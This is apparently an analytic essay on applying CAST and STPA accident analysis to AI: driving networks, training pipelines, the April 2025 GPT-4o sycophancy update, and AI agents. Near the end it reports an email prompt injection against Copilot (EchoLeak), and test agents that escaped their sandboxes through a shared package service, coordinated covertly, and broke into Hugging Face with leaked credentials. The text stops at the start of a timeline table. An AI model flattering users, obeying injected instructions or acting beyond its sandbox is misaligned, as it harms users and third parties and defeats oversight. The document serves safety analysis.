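Investigators of the Tempe crash could find out how Uber's software had classified Elaine Herzberg because it kept a list of objects, with a class and a predicted path for each. Some newer driving systems keep no such list. They use an end-to-end network, which takes in camera images and calculates a path for the car using weights, the numbers set by training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies such as Wayve already run such networks on public streets. If one of these cars hits somebody, a CAST analyst still has to ask what its process model was and why it was wrong, but it is not obvious where to look.

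The published work closest to this problem consists of STPAs, which are done before any accident, and laboratory studies of what happens inside networks. None of it is a CAST, so the applications to CAST below go beyond the claims in that work.

### Belief and rule in conventional software

Engineers often call the contents of a process model the controller's beliefs, without implying that a machine has a mind. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, keeps STAMP's division between process model and control algorithm. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains that in traditional control engineering, the process model may be a program that estimates the aircraft's state, while the control algorithm is the control law that acts on the estimate. Engineers write the two separately, so an investigator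 can read each on its own.

John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the *STPA Handbook*, describes a Learjet 60 accident in South Carolina in September 2008 (*STPA intro*, 2020). A tyre exploded during take-off and damaged the landing-gear sensors. The pilots commanded reverse thrust to stop, but the computer "believed" the aircraft was in flight, so it ignored the command and increased thrust instead. Refusing reverse thrust in flight is a sensible rule, but the computer applied it to an aircraft on the ground. The remedy is a better way to detect whether the aircraft is in the air.

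Sometimes the process model and the decision rule are both at fault. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, use a teaching example in which an uncrewed aircraft abandons a landing with too little fuel to try again. In its process model, the crosswind is too strong, but it inferred this from its sideways drift at altitude, without a measurement from the ground. Its rule is to abandon the landing at once in a strong crosswind, even when fuel is low. An analyst can recommend a wind sensor for the first flaw and a new order of priorities for the second. The rest of their slides cover a real aircraft flown by a neural network, and they don't try to separate its process model from its decision rule.

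### One failure, two explanations

Two functions express the division. At each moment *t*, the controller receives an observation *o(t)*, updates its process model *m(t)* and chooses an action *a(t)*:

*m(t) = f(m(t−1), o(t))*

*a(t) = g(m(t))*

The function *f* combines the previous process model with the new observation, and *g* is the control algorithm.

Suppose a car does not brake for a cyclist at night. Its process model holds a single number, the chance that there is an obstacle ahead, and its rule is to brake when that number reaches a threshold. Suppose also that an obstacle really is present in 60 percent of the situations that look like this one to the sensors, and that the engineers wanted the car to brake at 0.5. Two different controllers could have produced the crash:

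| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an obstacle in the process model | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Threshold for braking | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Result | No braking | No braking |
| What was wrong | The belief | The rule |
| Remedy | Better sensors, or more training on cyclists at night | A lower threshold |

Better sensors would not help car B, which already has the right number. More road tests may never show which car crashed. For any invertible function *h*, an analyst can build a second controller that stores *h(m)* wherever the first stores *m*. Its update function undoes *h*, applies *f* and then applies *h* again. Its control algorithm undoes *h* and applies *g*. If the two controllers start from matching states, their states match at every later step, and they always choose the same action.

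For the two cars, let *h* double every number up to 0.3, add 0.3 to numbers between 0.3 and 0.5, and squeeze numbers above 0.5 into the range from 0.8 to 1. This changes A's belief from 0.3 to 0.6 and its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, which turns car A into car B. Test drivers would see no difference between the two cars on any road.

Even if the cars behave identically, an investigator may need to know which one crashed. It hardly matters for an error this uniform, because lowering car A's threshold to 0.25 would make it brake in exactly the situations where car B would brake with a threshold of 0.5. It matters much more if car A underestimates only cyclists at night and judges everything else correctly. A lower threshold would then make it brake for many harmless things, which is the problem Uber's engineers feared. The difference also matters if the car uses the same number to choose its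 speed or to alert a supervisor, because a wrong belief, unlike a wrong braking threshold, affects all of those decisions.

Behaviour reveals something about the process model. If a car slows for a pedestrian who stepped behind a van two seconds ago, but not for the same van when nobody has stepped behind it, its internal state must differ between the two cases. However, behaviour can't establish whether that difference amounts to an estimate of 0.3 or 0.6, or to anything a person would call an estimate.

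An end-to-end network adds another difficulty because it has no marked boundary between *f* and *g*. It passes numbers through a series of layers, and an analyst could treat the output of almost any layer as the process model and the layers after it as the rule.

### Reading an object list

The process model is easiest to identify in systems that keep readable records. Many self-driving cars still have separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, and the object list that passes between them can serve as the process model, as it did for the Tempe crash.

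A list shows what a module reported, but the reason may lie in a trained network. An analyst can read that the software classified someone as a bicycle and still not know what in the image led to that label. Some end-to-end systems produce similar records as a by-product, such as a map of the occupied parts of the road or a forecast of how other road users will move. Gagvani and colleagues note that these extra outputs do not identify the internal features the planner uses. A network could therefore show a pedestrian on its map and plan a path as if the pedestrian were not there.

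*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) notes that end-to-end designs remove the interfaces that once let engineers test each module. A company could keep those interfaces so that crashes can still be explained, though it might lose some performance.

### Inferring a process model from behaviour

Analysts can also attribute to a network the beliefs that would explain its actions, as people do with animals and with each other. To do this, they must assume what the network was trying to achieve. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent's policy, meaning its rule for acting in each situation, together with its goal is enough to extract its model of the world, if the agent is capable enough across a range of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents with incomplete information in an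 unpredictable world.

In the braking example, an analyst needs to know that the threshold is 0.5 to conclude that the car's estimate was below 0.5. She also needs to know it to find out how much evidence raises the estimate to 0.5, which she could test by making the cyclist gradually easier to see until the car brakes.

Engineers know what reward they trained a network on, but an analyst can use it to work out the probabilities behind the network's decisions only if the network learned to estimate that reward correctly. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an emergency-braking system whose network estimates the total future reward from each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The expected loss from not braking is roughly the chance of an obstacle multiplied by the penalty for hitting it. A chance of 0.3 and a penalty of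 100 give an expected loss of 30, and so do a chance of 0.6 and a penalty of 50. If the penalty for braking is 40, the network does not brake in either case. An analyst who knows that the penalty for hitting an obstacle was 100 could divide 30 by 100 and get 0.3, but a gap between the estimated and true values would make that result unreliable. Qi and colleagues list such a gap as one of the possible faults, and an analyst has particular reason to suspect it after a crash.

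Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL-STPA* that a network's control logic is spread across its weights, so analysts cannot isolate the decision behind a particular action. Instead of describing the network's beliefs, they divide the mission into subtasks, disturb the conditions and record when the network fails. They tested a simulated delivery drone trained by trial and error over 20 million time steps. With no wind, it got past a single tree on all 20 attempts. It succeeded on 11 of 20 attempts in a wind of 9 metres per second, and on 40 percent in a wind of 18 metres per second. With three trees and no wind, it succeeded on 18 of 20.

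The results show where the drone is dangerous and give operators a limit on wind. The study describes the unsafe control action as avoiding the tree with the wrong amount of force. The drone may have miscalculated how far the wind would carry it, or detected the drift and corrected too little. The trajectories don't show which happened, and the study acknowledges that it offers statistical correlations rather than a causal understanding of the network's decisions. The study then added wind to the training, which might help in either case, but it does not report how the retrained drone performed.

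### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also search for the variables inside the network. They record its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input, and look for patterns that correspond to things people can name. A common tool is the probe, a simple program trained to predict a variable, such as speed, from the activations. Because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, recent studies also use sparse autoencoders, which represent the activations as a small number of active features. A researcher can then change a feature and see whether the output changes.

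Gagvani and colleagues did this with a driving network they had built. It planned from one front-camera image, the car's own motion over the past four seconds, and an instruction to go left, right or straight. Groups of features matched the instruction with 98.3 percent accuracy. This result reveals little about how the network represented the road, since the instruction was one of its inputs.

In another experiment, closer to the CAST question, the researchers edited images to turn green lights red or add stop signs or pedestrians, leaving the other inputs unchanged. In one case, changing the light switched the planned path from driving on to a full stop. They then took the features that had responded most strongly to each edit and amplified them one at a time. If such a feature were the part of the network's process model that represented a pedestrian in the road, amplifying it should have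 increased braking. The effect went in the expected direction in 61 percent of cases, compared with about half for guessing. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edited image accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in its effect on braking. An analyst who finds a feature that responds to pedestrians therefore learns little about whether it makes the car brake. The tests also examined only the network's plans for recorded scenes, not its actual driving.

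Motzkus and Bernhard found the same gap between what a model detects and what it uses. In two published driving models, they ranked features by activity and by influence on the chosen path, and the two rankings could differ considerably. Several features responded to a car ahead. One of them affected collision scores, as expected, but also the score for obeying traffic lights. The model had probably learned to treat a car close in front as a sign of a junction or a red light, because they often appeared together in the training data.

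Suppose a car with such a network ran a red light on an empty road, and an analyst wanted to know whether the network had detected the light. Its estimate might have depended partly on the light and partly on whether anyone had stopped in front of the car, and nobody had. Reporting that the car "did not see the light" would describe this poorly and would probably lead the company to look for a fault in the camera.

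Interpretability methods already give firmer answers about feedback. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's images from one model, its features did not change. A diagram of the control structure would show the rear camera as feedback to the controller, but this model had learned not to use it. That finding would be valuable in a CAST analysis of a collision involving traffic from behind, and it doesn't require a theory of what the network believed.

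Interventions can also mislead, for much the same reason that behaviour does. To show that a network uses a certain algorithm, a researcher looks for a mapping between its activations and the algorithm's variables, then changes the activations and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm fits any network if the mapping can be any function. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights. The mapping has the same role as *h* in the braking example, so an analyst who can choose any mapping can find whichever process model she is looking for.

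Researchers usually guard against this by allowing only linear mappings, which just scale and add activations. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store information this way, and the evidence from language models may not apply to driving.

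Unlike an investigator of people, an investigator of a network can rerun the crash as often as she likes, changing one thing at a time, if the company has kept the sensor recordings and the exact weights. In the cyclist case, she might first find a feature that reliably tracks obstacles in many other scenes. If that feature was low before the crash and raising it makes the car brake, the belief was probably at fault. If it was already high and the car still drove on, the rule may be at fault instead. This would be weak evidence if the features were as loosely connected to braking as those in the Gagvani study, but it would be better than a guess from behaviour alone.

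STPA analysts have mostly not examined the inside of the network. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts, and in every one the smallest unit of analysis was a whole component. Their own method, DeepSTPA, draws control loops between a network's layers. Using ordinary STPA on the emergency-braking system, an analyst finds that the learned component might not send the right braking signal. With DeepSTPA, the analyst can also identify possible reasons, such as an early layer scanning the image too coarsely and losing information, or the network wrongly estimating an action's value.

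These reasons are more specific, but they don't separate belief from rule. Coarse scanning could corrupt a process model before it forms, while a wrong value estimate mixes belief and rule. Either problem could affect almost any network of this type, and the study doesn't trace an actual failure to either. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA, by their own judgment, as more comprehensive than STPA but also slower, costlier and harder to use.

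### Asking what the developers believed

An analyst can interview the people who built a network about their mental models of it. In the cyclist case, the engineers may have thought the car detected cyclists as well by night as by day because its average test score was high. The analyst could then ask why nobody reported the night-time score separately. The engineers' mistaken belief would be an ordinary CAST finding with an ordinary remedy, whether car A or car B crashed. DeepSTPA similarly traces some hazards to developers' mistakes, such as an incomplete reward function.

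Documents can reveal a developer's mental model too. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that their drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its basic training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second. But they had defined coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle as a hazard, and the drone flew closer than that even when passing a single tree in still air. It didn't crash, and they proposed retraining it with a penalty for getting too close. An analyst investigating a later crash would still want to know why they judged the drone safe after it had repeatedly entered a hazardous state.

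This approach can explain why a company trained and released the network as it did, but not what the network's process model contained when it failed. Developers may also have had no view on the tradeoffs the network makes. An engineer who writes a braking threshold has to choose a number, but an engineer who trains an end-to-end network can release it without considering how it weighs the risk of hitting a cyclist against the risk of braking for a false alarm.

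### Constraints without a process model

A defender of CAST can reply that safety doesn't require knowing a network's process model. The analyst can treat the network as a source of unpredictable commands and ask whether the rest of the control structure would contain them. For example, a rule that keeps a robotaxi still after a collision like the one in the Cruise case doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the network.

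Bowers, a flight test engineer, and Thomas took this approach with the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron flew in July 2023 under the control of networks trained in simulation. Before the flight, they applied STPA on the assumption that the networks "could do anything at any time" and examined whether the surrounding safeguards were sufficient. One safeguard limited each command to a permitted range, another switched the networks off if the aircraft exceeded speed or altitude limits, and a remote pilot could take over at any moment.

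The analysis found weaknesses in all three. The command limiter checked each command separately, so it would pass commands that were dangerous in combination. It also kept no record of past commands, so it could not stop the network from swinging the controls further and further in alternate directions. Testers could not easily change the speed and altitude limits, and had to fly up to the real limits to test the automatic switch-off. The remote pilot's display showed when "autonomy mode" was on, but the network was not always in control in that mode. MIT AeroAstro's announcement of an award for the 2023 paper, *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper*, describes the possible confusion as potentially catastrophic. It adds that a scripted manoeuvre for handing the aircraft back to the pilot created new risks. The aircraft had already been through the usual airworthiness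 and safety assessments.

These findings are useful, and none depends on the network's process model. The last weakness concerns a pilot's mental model, which the team could improve with a clearer display. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the model's internal workings aside. It applies STPA to AI coding agents at an AI developer, and its findings concern the monitoring, review and governance around the model.

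Hobbs and colleagues go further and give the outer safeguard a readable process model. Their STPA covers a planned flight test in which a network flies an aircraft in formation with one flown by a human pilot. A separate program tracks both aircraft and checks each command from the network, passing on safe commands and replacing unsafe ones with the closest safe command. The program must also recognise approaching danger, since a wingman still just far enough from the leader may be closing too fast to avoid a collision. If this safeguard failed, investigators could examine its estimate and its rule separately, much as they did with the Learjet's computer.

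A safeguard that doesn't use a neural network works well for aircraft because position, speed and altitude are easy to measure without one. It works less well for a car that has to avoid cyclists, because the safeguard must detect a cyclist before it can brake, and it may need another trained network to do that. A second network can still prevent crashes if it makes different mistakes from the first, but if both failed to detect a cyclist, investigators of the crash would have two unreadable process models instead of one.

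It also fails when no response is safe in every situation. The XQ-58A's remote pilot could take over in open sky, with the crew of another aircraft watching nearby. But a car that brakes hard for a shadow on a busy road may be hit from behind. A rule to brake when in doubt therefore has to specify how much doubt is enough, which again requires choosing between 0.5 and 0.8.

After a crash, it is also hard to decide whether a repaired network can go back on the road. Uber's engineers could show that they had changed the code that discarded Herzberg's tracking history. A company with an end-to-end network might add the crash and a few hundred similar scenes to its training data and show that the car now brakes in all of them. The network may have learned to recognise cyclists at night, or only cyclists on roads that look like that one. A regulator cannot use external constraints to find out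 which it learned, and new test scenes will reveal the difference only if someone thinks to include the right ones.

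## Do training data and the training pipeline count as controllers?

People decide whether to add crash scenes to a network's training data long before the car meets its next cyclist. An analysis that begins with the deployed car leaves such decisions out. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helped to allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Every cost record could have been accurate. The developers' mistake was to use cost as a proxy for illness, and they made it even though they were explicitly worried about bias.

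To explain a mistake like that, a CAST analyst has to add the training pipeline to the control structure and decide which parts of it are controllers. The decision matters because the analyst must explain why each controller's action seemed reasonable at the time, and that question doesn't apply to a dataset. The published pipeline studies described below use STPA or an extension of it. The account of a ChatGPT update is reconstructed from its developer's own reports.

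### Where training fits

Training belongs near the bottom of the development side of Leveson's control structure, where programmers would otherwise write the code. Engineers choose data, a reward and a set of tests, and a program called an optimiser then produces the behaviour by adjusting the network's weights. *From Silos to Systems* notes that developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns from them. They therefore depend on test results more than ordinary programmers do, because ordinary programmers can also read their code.

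Training also ties development more closely to operation. In Leveson's diagram, the people who operate a system send problem reports to the people who design it, and someone reads them. When a company trains on records of how customers use its product, those records can change the next version without any engineer reading them.

### The four conditions, element by element

A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the process and a way to observe it. The guideline in *From Silos to Systems* repeats these conditions and adds a useful rule for diagrams: an input that one part hands to another is not a control action, because it does not constrain the receiver's behaviour. Applied to a typical pipeline, the conditions give this result:

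| Element | Goal | Way to act | Model of the process | What it observes | How to draw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | None | None; an optimiser uses it | None | Nothing | Input or record |
| Labelling team | Follow the instructions | Labels and ratings | Beliefs about what a good answer is | The examples, but often not the trained model | Controller of the labels |
| Reward model | None of its own | None; it returns a score | A learned estimate of what people prefer | The answer it scores | Sensor |
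| Optimiser | Raise the score | Changing the weights | An estimate of how a small change in the weights alters the score | Scores during training | Automated controller |
| Evaluation suite | None | None, unless a bad result blocks release automatically | None | The model's answers to test questions | Feedback channel |
| Release committee | Release a useful and safe model | Approving, delaying or withdrawing it | Members' beliefs about the model | Test results, trials, testers' reports | Controller |

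A dataset strongly influences a model, but it isn't a controller because it has no goal and receives no feedback about what the model learned. If the model keeps missing cyclists, the dataset stays the same until somebody adds more pictures. Leveson's classification of control flaws covers this kind of problem as a missing or wrong input to the controlled process. The people who choose the data do meet the conditions for a controller, at least in principle. In the health-care case, the developers had a goal and the power to pick a different target, but their process model was wrong about what cost measured.

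The optimiser counts as a controller in the same limited sense as a thermostat. Its goal is a high score, which is a safety constraint only if the engineers have built safety into the score. The reward model is harder to classify because it does the jobs of both the thermostat's dial, which sets the goal, and its thermometer, which measures the room. Its scores define which answers are better and are also the optimiser's only evidence that the answers have improved. If the scores favour the wrong answers, nothing inside the loop will reveal it. *From Silos to Systems* treats the reward model of an insulin-dosing program as part of that program's control algorithm, which is also reasonable. Under either classification, the people who built or chose the reward model are controllers at a level above it.

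### The case for calling data a controller

*From Silos to Systems* warns against giving the parts of an AI system fixed roles, and it includes datasets among the parts that could be controllers or controlled processes. One of its cases is a model under development at a Dutch hospital to warn of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. The alarm is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it, because it then constrains what they do. This argument works for the alarm because the alarm takes in data about a patient and issues something like an instruction. In the paper's diagrams for this case, the dataset is a controlled process at one stage and an input at the next.

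Leveson makes a better argument: controls need not involve a controller. A fence or a containment vessel is a passive control, which keeps people safe just by being there. A dataset can be a control in the same way. If engineers remove every sexual image from a training set, the gap in the data limits what the model can draw. But an investigator who finds a hole in a fence asks who put the fence up and who was supposed to inspect it, and a flawed dataset calls for the same questions.

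The hardest case is data that changes in response to the model. The Dutch tax authority's monitoring list, for example, influenced whom the risk models flagged and was then used to train them. Even there, the list was a record, and the controllers were the officials and software that put people on it. In pipelines that select new training examples automatically, the selection software may well meet all four conditions for a controller, so it should have its own box in the diagram.

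Whether to call training data or the training pipeline a controller is partly a matter of drawing convention. Labeling a dataset a controller does little harm if the team still asks who chose the data and what they knew. The danger is that the team finds "biased data" and stops investigating. Kroll and colleagues similarly complain that treating a large model as a single component hides the many inputs and human choices inside it.

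### What analysts found in development

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to models that generate images from written prompts. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models and held workshops with 15 artists. They then analysed three stages separately: preparing the training data, combining the model with its safety filters, and an artist's use of the finished product.

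The study models three controllers at the data stage: a responsible-AI team that sets requirements, a product team that designs filters and picks thresholds, and the automated filter itself. It identifies 22 unsafe control actions from these controllers' four control actions. In one, the responsible-AI team delivers its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the filters. At the next stage, the study found that the product team might never see the results from the filter that screens finished images, and so might set the wrong limits on the model. An analysis of the artist's use alone can find that the software blocks a filmmaker's prompts, but it cannot show who set the threshold or what information they lacked.

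Rismani and colleagues also ran a failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that lists how each step of a process can go wrong. Using both methods, they found that a filter for non-English text might discard new English words, which often originate in marginalised groups. They found the late requirements only with STPA, because it examines how one team's actions affect another's. The study was a proof of concept. They assumed a plausible division of work between the teams, left out the collection of the original data, and did not investigate an actual failure.

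The sepsis case shows more specifically what an analysis of deployment would miss. One hazard at the data stage is a training set with features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model that learned from these features could score well on old records by detecting the doctors' suspicion, but it would be useless as an early warning, which has to come before anyone suspects sepsis. An analyst who studied only the ward would see late alarms and might blame the threshold or the doctors. The STPA identifies a possible earlier cause, a data team that did not ask physicians what the records meant.

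The DeepSTPA method of Qi and colleagues examines a network's layers and also the stages of its lifecycle, from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. Only two of the 31 papers in their survey had modelled development. Their emergency-braking network learns by trial and error, so the developer prepares simulated scenarios and a reward function instead of data. They found that a developer might write an incomplete reward function at that stage, for instance by forgetting a secondary goal. During training, a developer might choose the wrong hyperparameters, the settings that govern how the network learns.

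According to Qi and colleagues, the original STPA cannot identify such errors unless the analyst models the development stages. The STPA they used for comparison covered only a braking system in operation, although Leveson's control structure had included a development side years earlier. The comparison shows that analysts should model development, but not that they need a new method to do so. DeepSTPA also draws data passing between stages as a control action, contrary to the rule in *From Silos to Systems*. This matters little in the braking case, because a developer is responsible for both the reward and hyperparameter errors.

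### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

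OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short, and the software developer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good postmortem of a service outage. In both, OpenAI is describing its own conduct, and neither uses CAST.

OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns but did not report injuries to particular people. In this reconstruction, the losses are distress and harmful decisions, and the hazard is ChatGPT endorsing whatever a user says, whether or not it is true or good for them. The safety constraint was already written in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

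During this kind of training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the optimiser makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

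An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can combine this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 0.4 points ahead. The optimiser favours whichever answer has the higher weighted total.

| Version | Weight of primary signal | Weight of user ratings | Frank answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
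| Before the update | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Ratings added | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Primary signal weakened | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Both changes | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

The frank answer still beats the sycophantic one after either change alone, but loses to it when both are made. So engineers who tested the changes one at a time would find no sycophancy.

OpenAI did test the combined model before release. Its controllers had roughly the following process models, which are partly inferences from the company's description:

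| Controller | Process model | Feedback that would have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | An estimate of which changes to the weights raise the reward | A reward signal that marked down flattery strongly enough |
| Engineers who chose the reward signals | Changes that help separately will help together | Sycophancy scores for the combined model |
| Staff who designed the tests | The tests cover the behaviour that matters | Findings from OpenAI's own research on emotional reliance |
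| Expert testers | The model feels slightly off, perhaps in tone or style | Test conversations designed to bring out sycophancy |
| Those who decided on release | Good scores and happy users outweigh a vague unease | A measure of quality that did not depend on users' approval |

The last row involves a weakness that OpenAI does not spell out in its account. Before release, the company ran an A/B test that compared a small number of users' reactions to the new model with reactions to the old one. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of information that the new reward signal used. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved. The A/B result was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, and it could not have exposed a fault in the ratings. Leveson states the general principle that a control system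 performs no better than its measuring channel.

Staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but the company had not turned any of this into a test that a new version had to pass. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody in that group explicitly reported sycophancy. The decision-makers chose to launch after weighing this unease against good results on offline tests, which measure a model's answers to prepared questions, and a favourable trial with users.

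Their choice is easier to understand given what could block a launch. The safety tests with that power dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI also checked answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide. It used its measures of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Testers who felt that something was wrong had no metric or rule to cite. OpenAI also expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance.

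The two accounts propose different kinds of remedy. In the first, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This would change the reward, but satisfaction is still a form of approval. The second account adds tests for sycophancy, which improve the decision-makers' feedback, and a commitment to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good, which changes their control algorithm. The commitment could catch more than the tests, because there may be no test for the next unwanted trait. It would also be harder to carry out, because the decision-makers would have to hold back a popular model based on a few colleagues' impressions.

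### Tracing behaviour back to a choice

OpenAI calls its explanation of the training an "early assessment" and says that the changes "may have played a part". Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. Investigators of the Tempe crash could point to the rule that discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history. A network's weights contain no comparable rule, so the direct way to learn what a training change did is to train again without it.

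Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical. Three changes can occur in eight combinations and ten changes in 1,024, and each combination needs its own training run. Leaving out one change at a time takes only ten extra runs, but the results are easy to misread. In the invented example, removing either change would cure the flattery, so two teams could each conclude that the other's change was the cause. CAST handles this better than a search for a root cause because it can list both changes. Several of its recommendations also hold whichever change mattered most, including that OpenAI needed a sycophancy test and a way to act on its testers' doubts.

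Delay is another obstacle. The April update went wrong within days, with a user base that OpenAI put at 500 million people a week, but dependence on a chatbot might take months to develop, and a short trial would miss it. In the meantime, people's use of a product can change while its tests stay the same. Leveson calls this asynchronous evolution. Her example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused Ariane 4's inertial reference software on a different trajectory and was lost shortly after launch. OpenAI's release tests had not caught up with people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company says it had not seen as much even a year earlier.

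Some of the decisions are made outside the company under investigation. *From Silos to Systems* observes that model developers often use datasets that another group collected at another time, with no feedback loop between the two groups. Yet its guideline tells analysts to set the system boundary around the parts that designers have some control over, which can leave out the supplier of a dataset or of a base model, a general model that another company adapts. That boundary makes sense before a loss, when designers want requirements they can act on, but after a loss it can hide why the data was faulty. A CAST analyst should therefore draw the supplier as a controller even if its process model is unknown, and ask what it told the buyer about the data and whether the buyer could report problems. If the supplier will not answer, the analyst can still examine why the buyer released a product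 built on data it could not inspect, and whether a regulator could have required the supplier to disclose more.

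## How well does CAST fit failures of AI agents built on language models?

An AI agent built on a language model takes a task in plain language, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. It belongs at two levels of a control diagram because it controls outside systems by sending messages, changing files and running code, while its developer has to control it through training, instructions, permissions and monitoring. Uber's test operator had a similar position between the car and her managers. Unlike a thermostat, which has a separate dial and thermometer, an agent receives both its instructions and its information about the world as text, so information can act as a command.

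*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would pass on confidential data without the user doing anything. A control diagram would show the inbox as a source of information, but this email let the attacker control Copilot. Public accounts don't show whether Copilot misidentified the instructions as the user's own or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators of neural networks that drive cars must likewise decide whether a failure came from an incorrect representation of the situation or an incorrect rule for responding to it.

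The main case here is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The facts come from OpenAI's technical report and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Neither report uses CAST, so the analysis of the breach is a reconstruction. Two published STPA studies show how an analyst might have diagrammed such a system in advance.

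### Control structures for agents

Carlucci and colleagues published their STPA of a coding agent in June 2026, a month before the breach. They modelled a generic AI company from public documents. The three controllers in its control structure are a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer, and an agent that changes the company's code. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team stops the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output.

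Carlucci and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. The team may see the need to stop the agent but have to follow a decision procedure that takes too long. Or someone else in the company may have the warning, but it is delayed in a queue or lost before it reaches the team.

They also checked what AI companies publish about their governance, using STECA, a related method for reviewing early descriptions of a system. The documents mention a power to pause or restrict agents without naming who holds it, and they name someone who can expand a deployment but no one who can cut it back. The companies may have assigned these powers privately, so the finding covers only what outsiders can verify.

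*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a much smaller system, a calendar agent that can list and change events and send emails. A user adds a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to a colleague, even though no tool has malfunctioned and nobody has attacked the system.

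To anticipate such cases, Doshi and colleagues list the people the agent affects, what each person values, and the losses that would follow if the agent disregarded those values. They turn the losses into requirements and then into exact rules, for example that an email must not contain private information that its recipient should not see. Software outside the agent would check each tool call against the rules before the call runs, then block it, allow it, require certain follow-up steps, or ask the user if the case is uncertain. They had not yet built this software, but they exhaustively searched action sequences up to a fixed length in a formal model of the calendar agent and found no way to break the rules.

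That result depends on the model listing what each tool can do and on software the agent cannot tamper with. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with narrow tasks, because precise requirements are hard to write for general-purpose ones. OpenAI's agents had a narrow task, but they found uses for their tools that the tools' designers had not intended.

### The breach of Hugging Face

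OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It gave the agents access to a shared internal service so they could install software packages.

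The agents misused this service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and broke in using these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

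The losses were the confidentiality of Hugging Face's data and the integrity of its systems. The hazard was an agent acting on systems outside its test. One safety constraint is that agents in an evaluation must not be able to do this, and another is that someone must stop them in time if they do. The events leading to the breach began two months earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people saw or did |
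|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a request for other agents on the shared service | |
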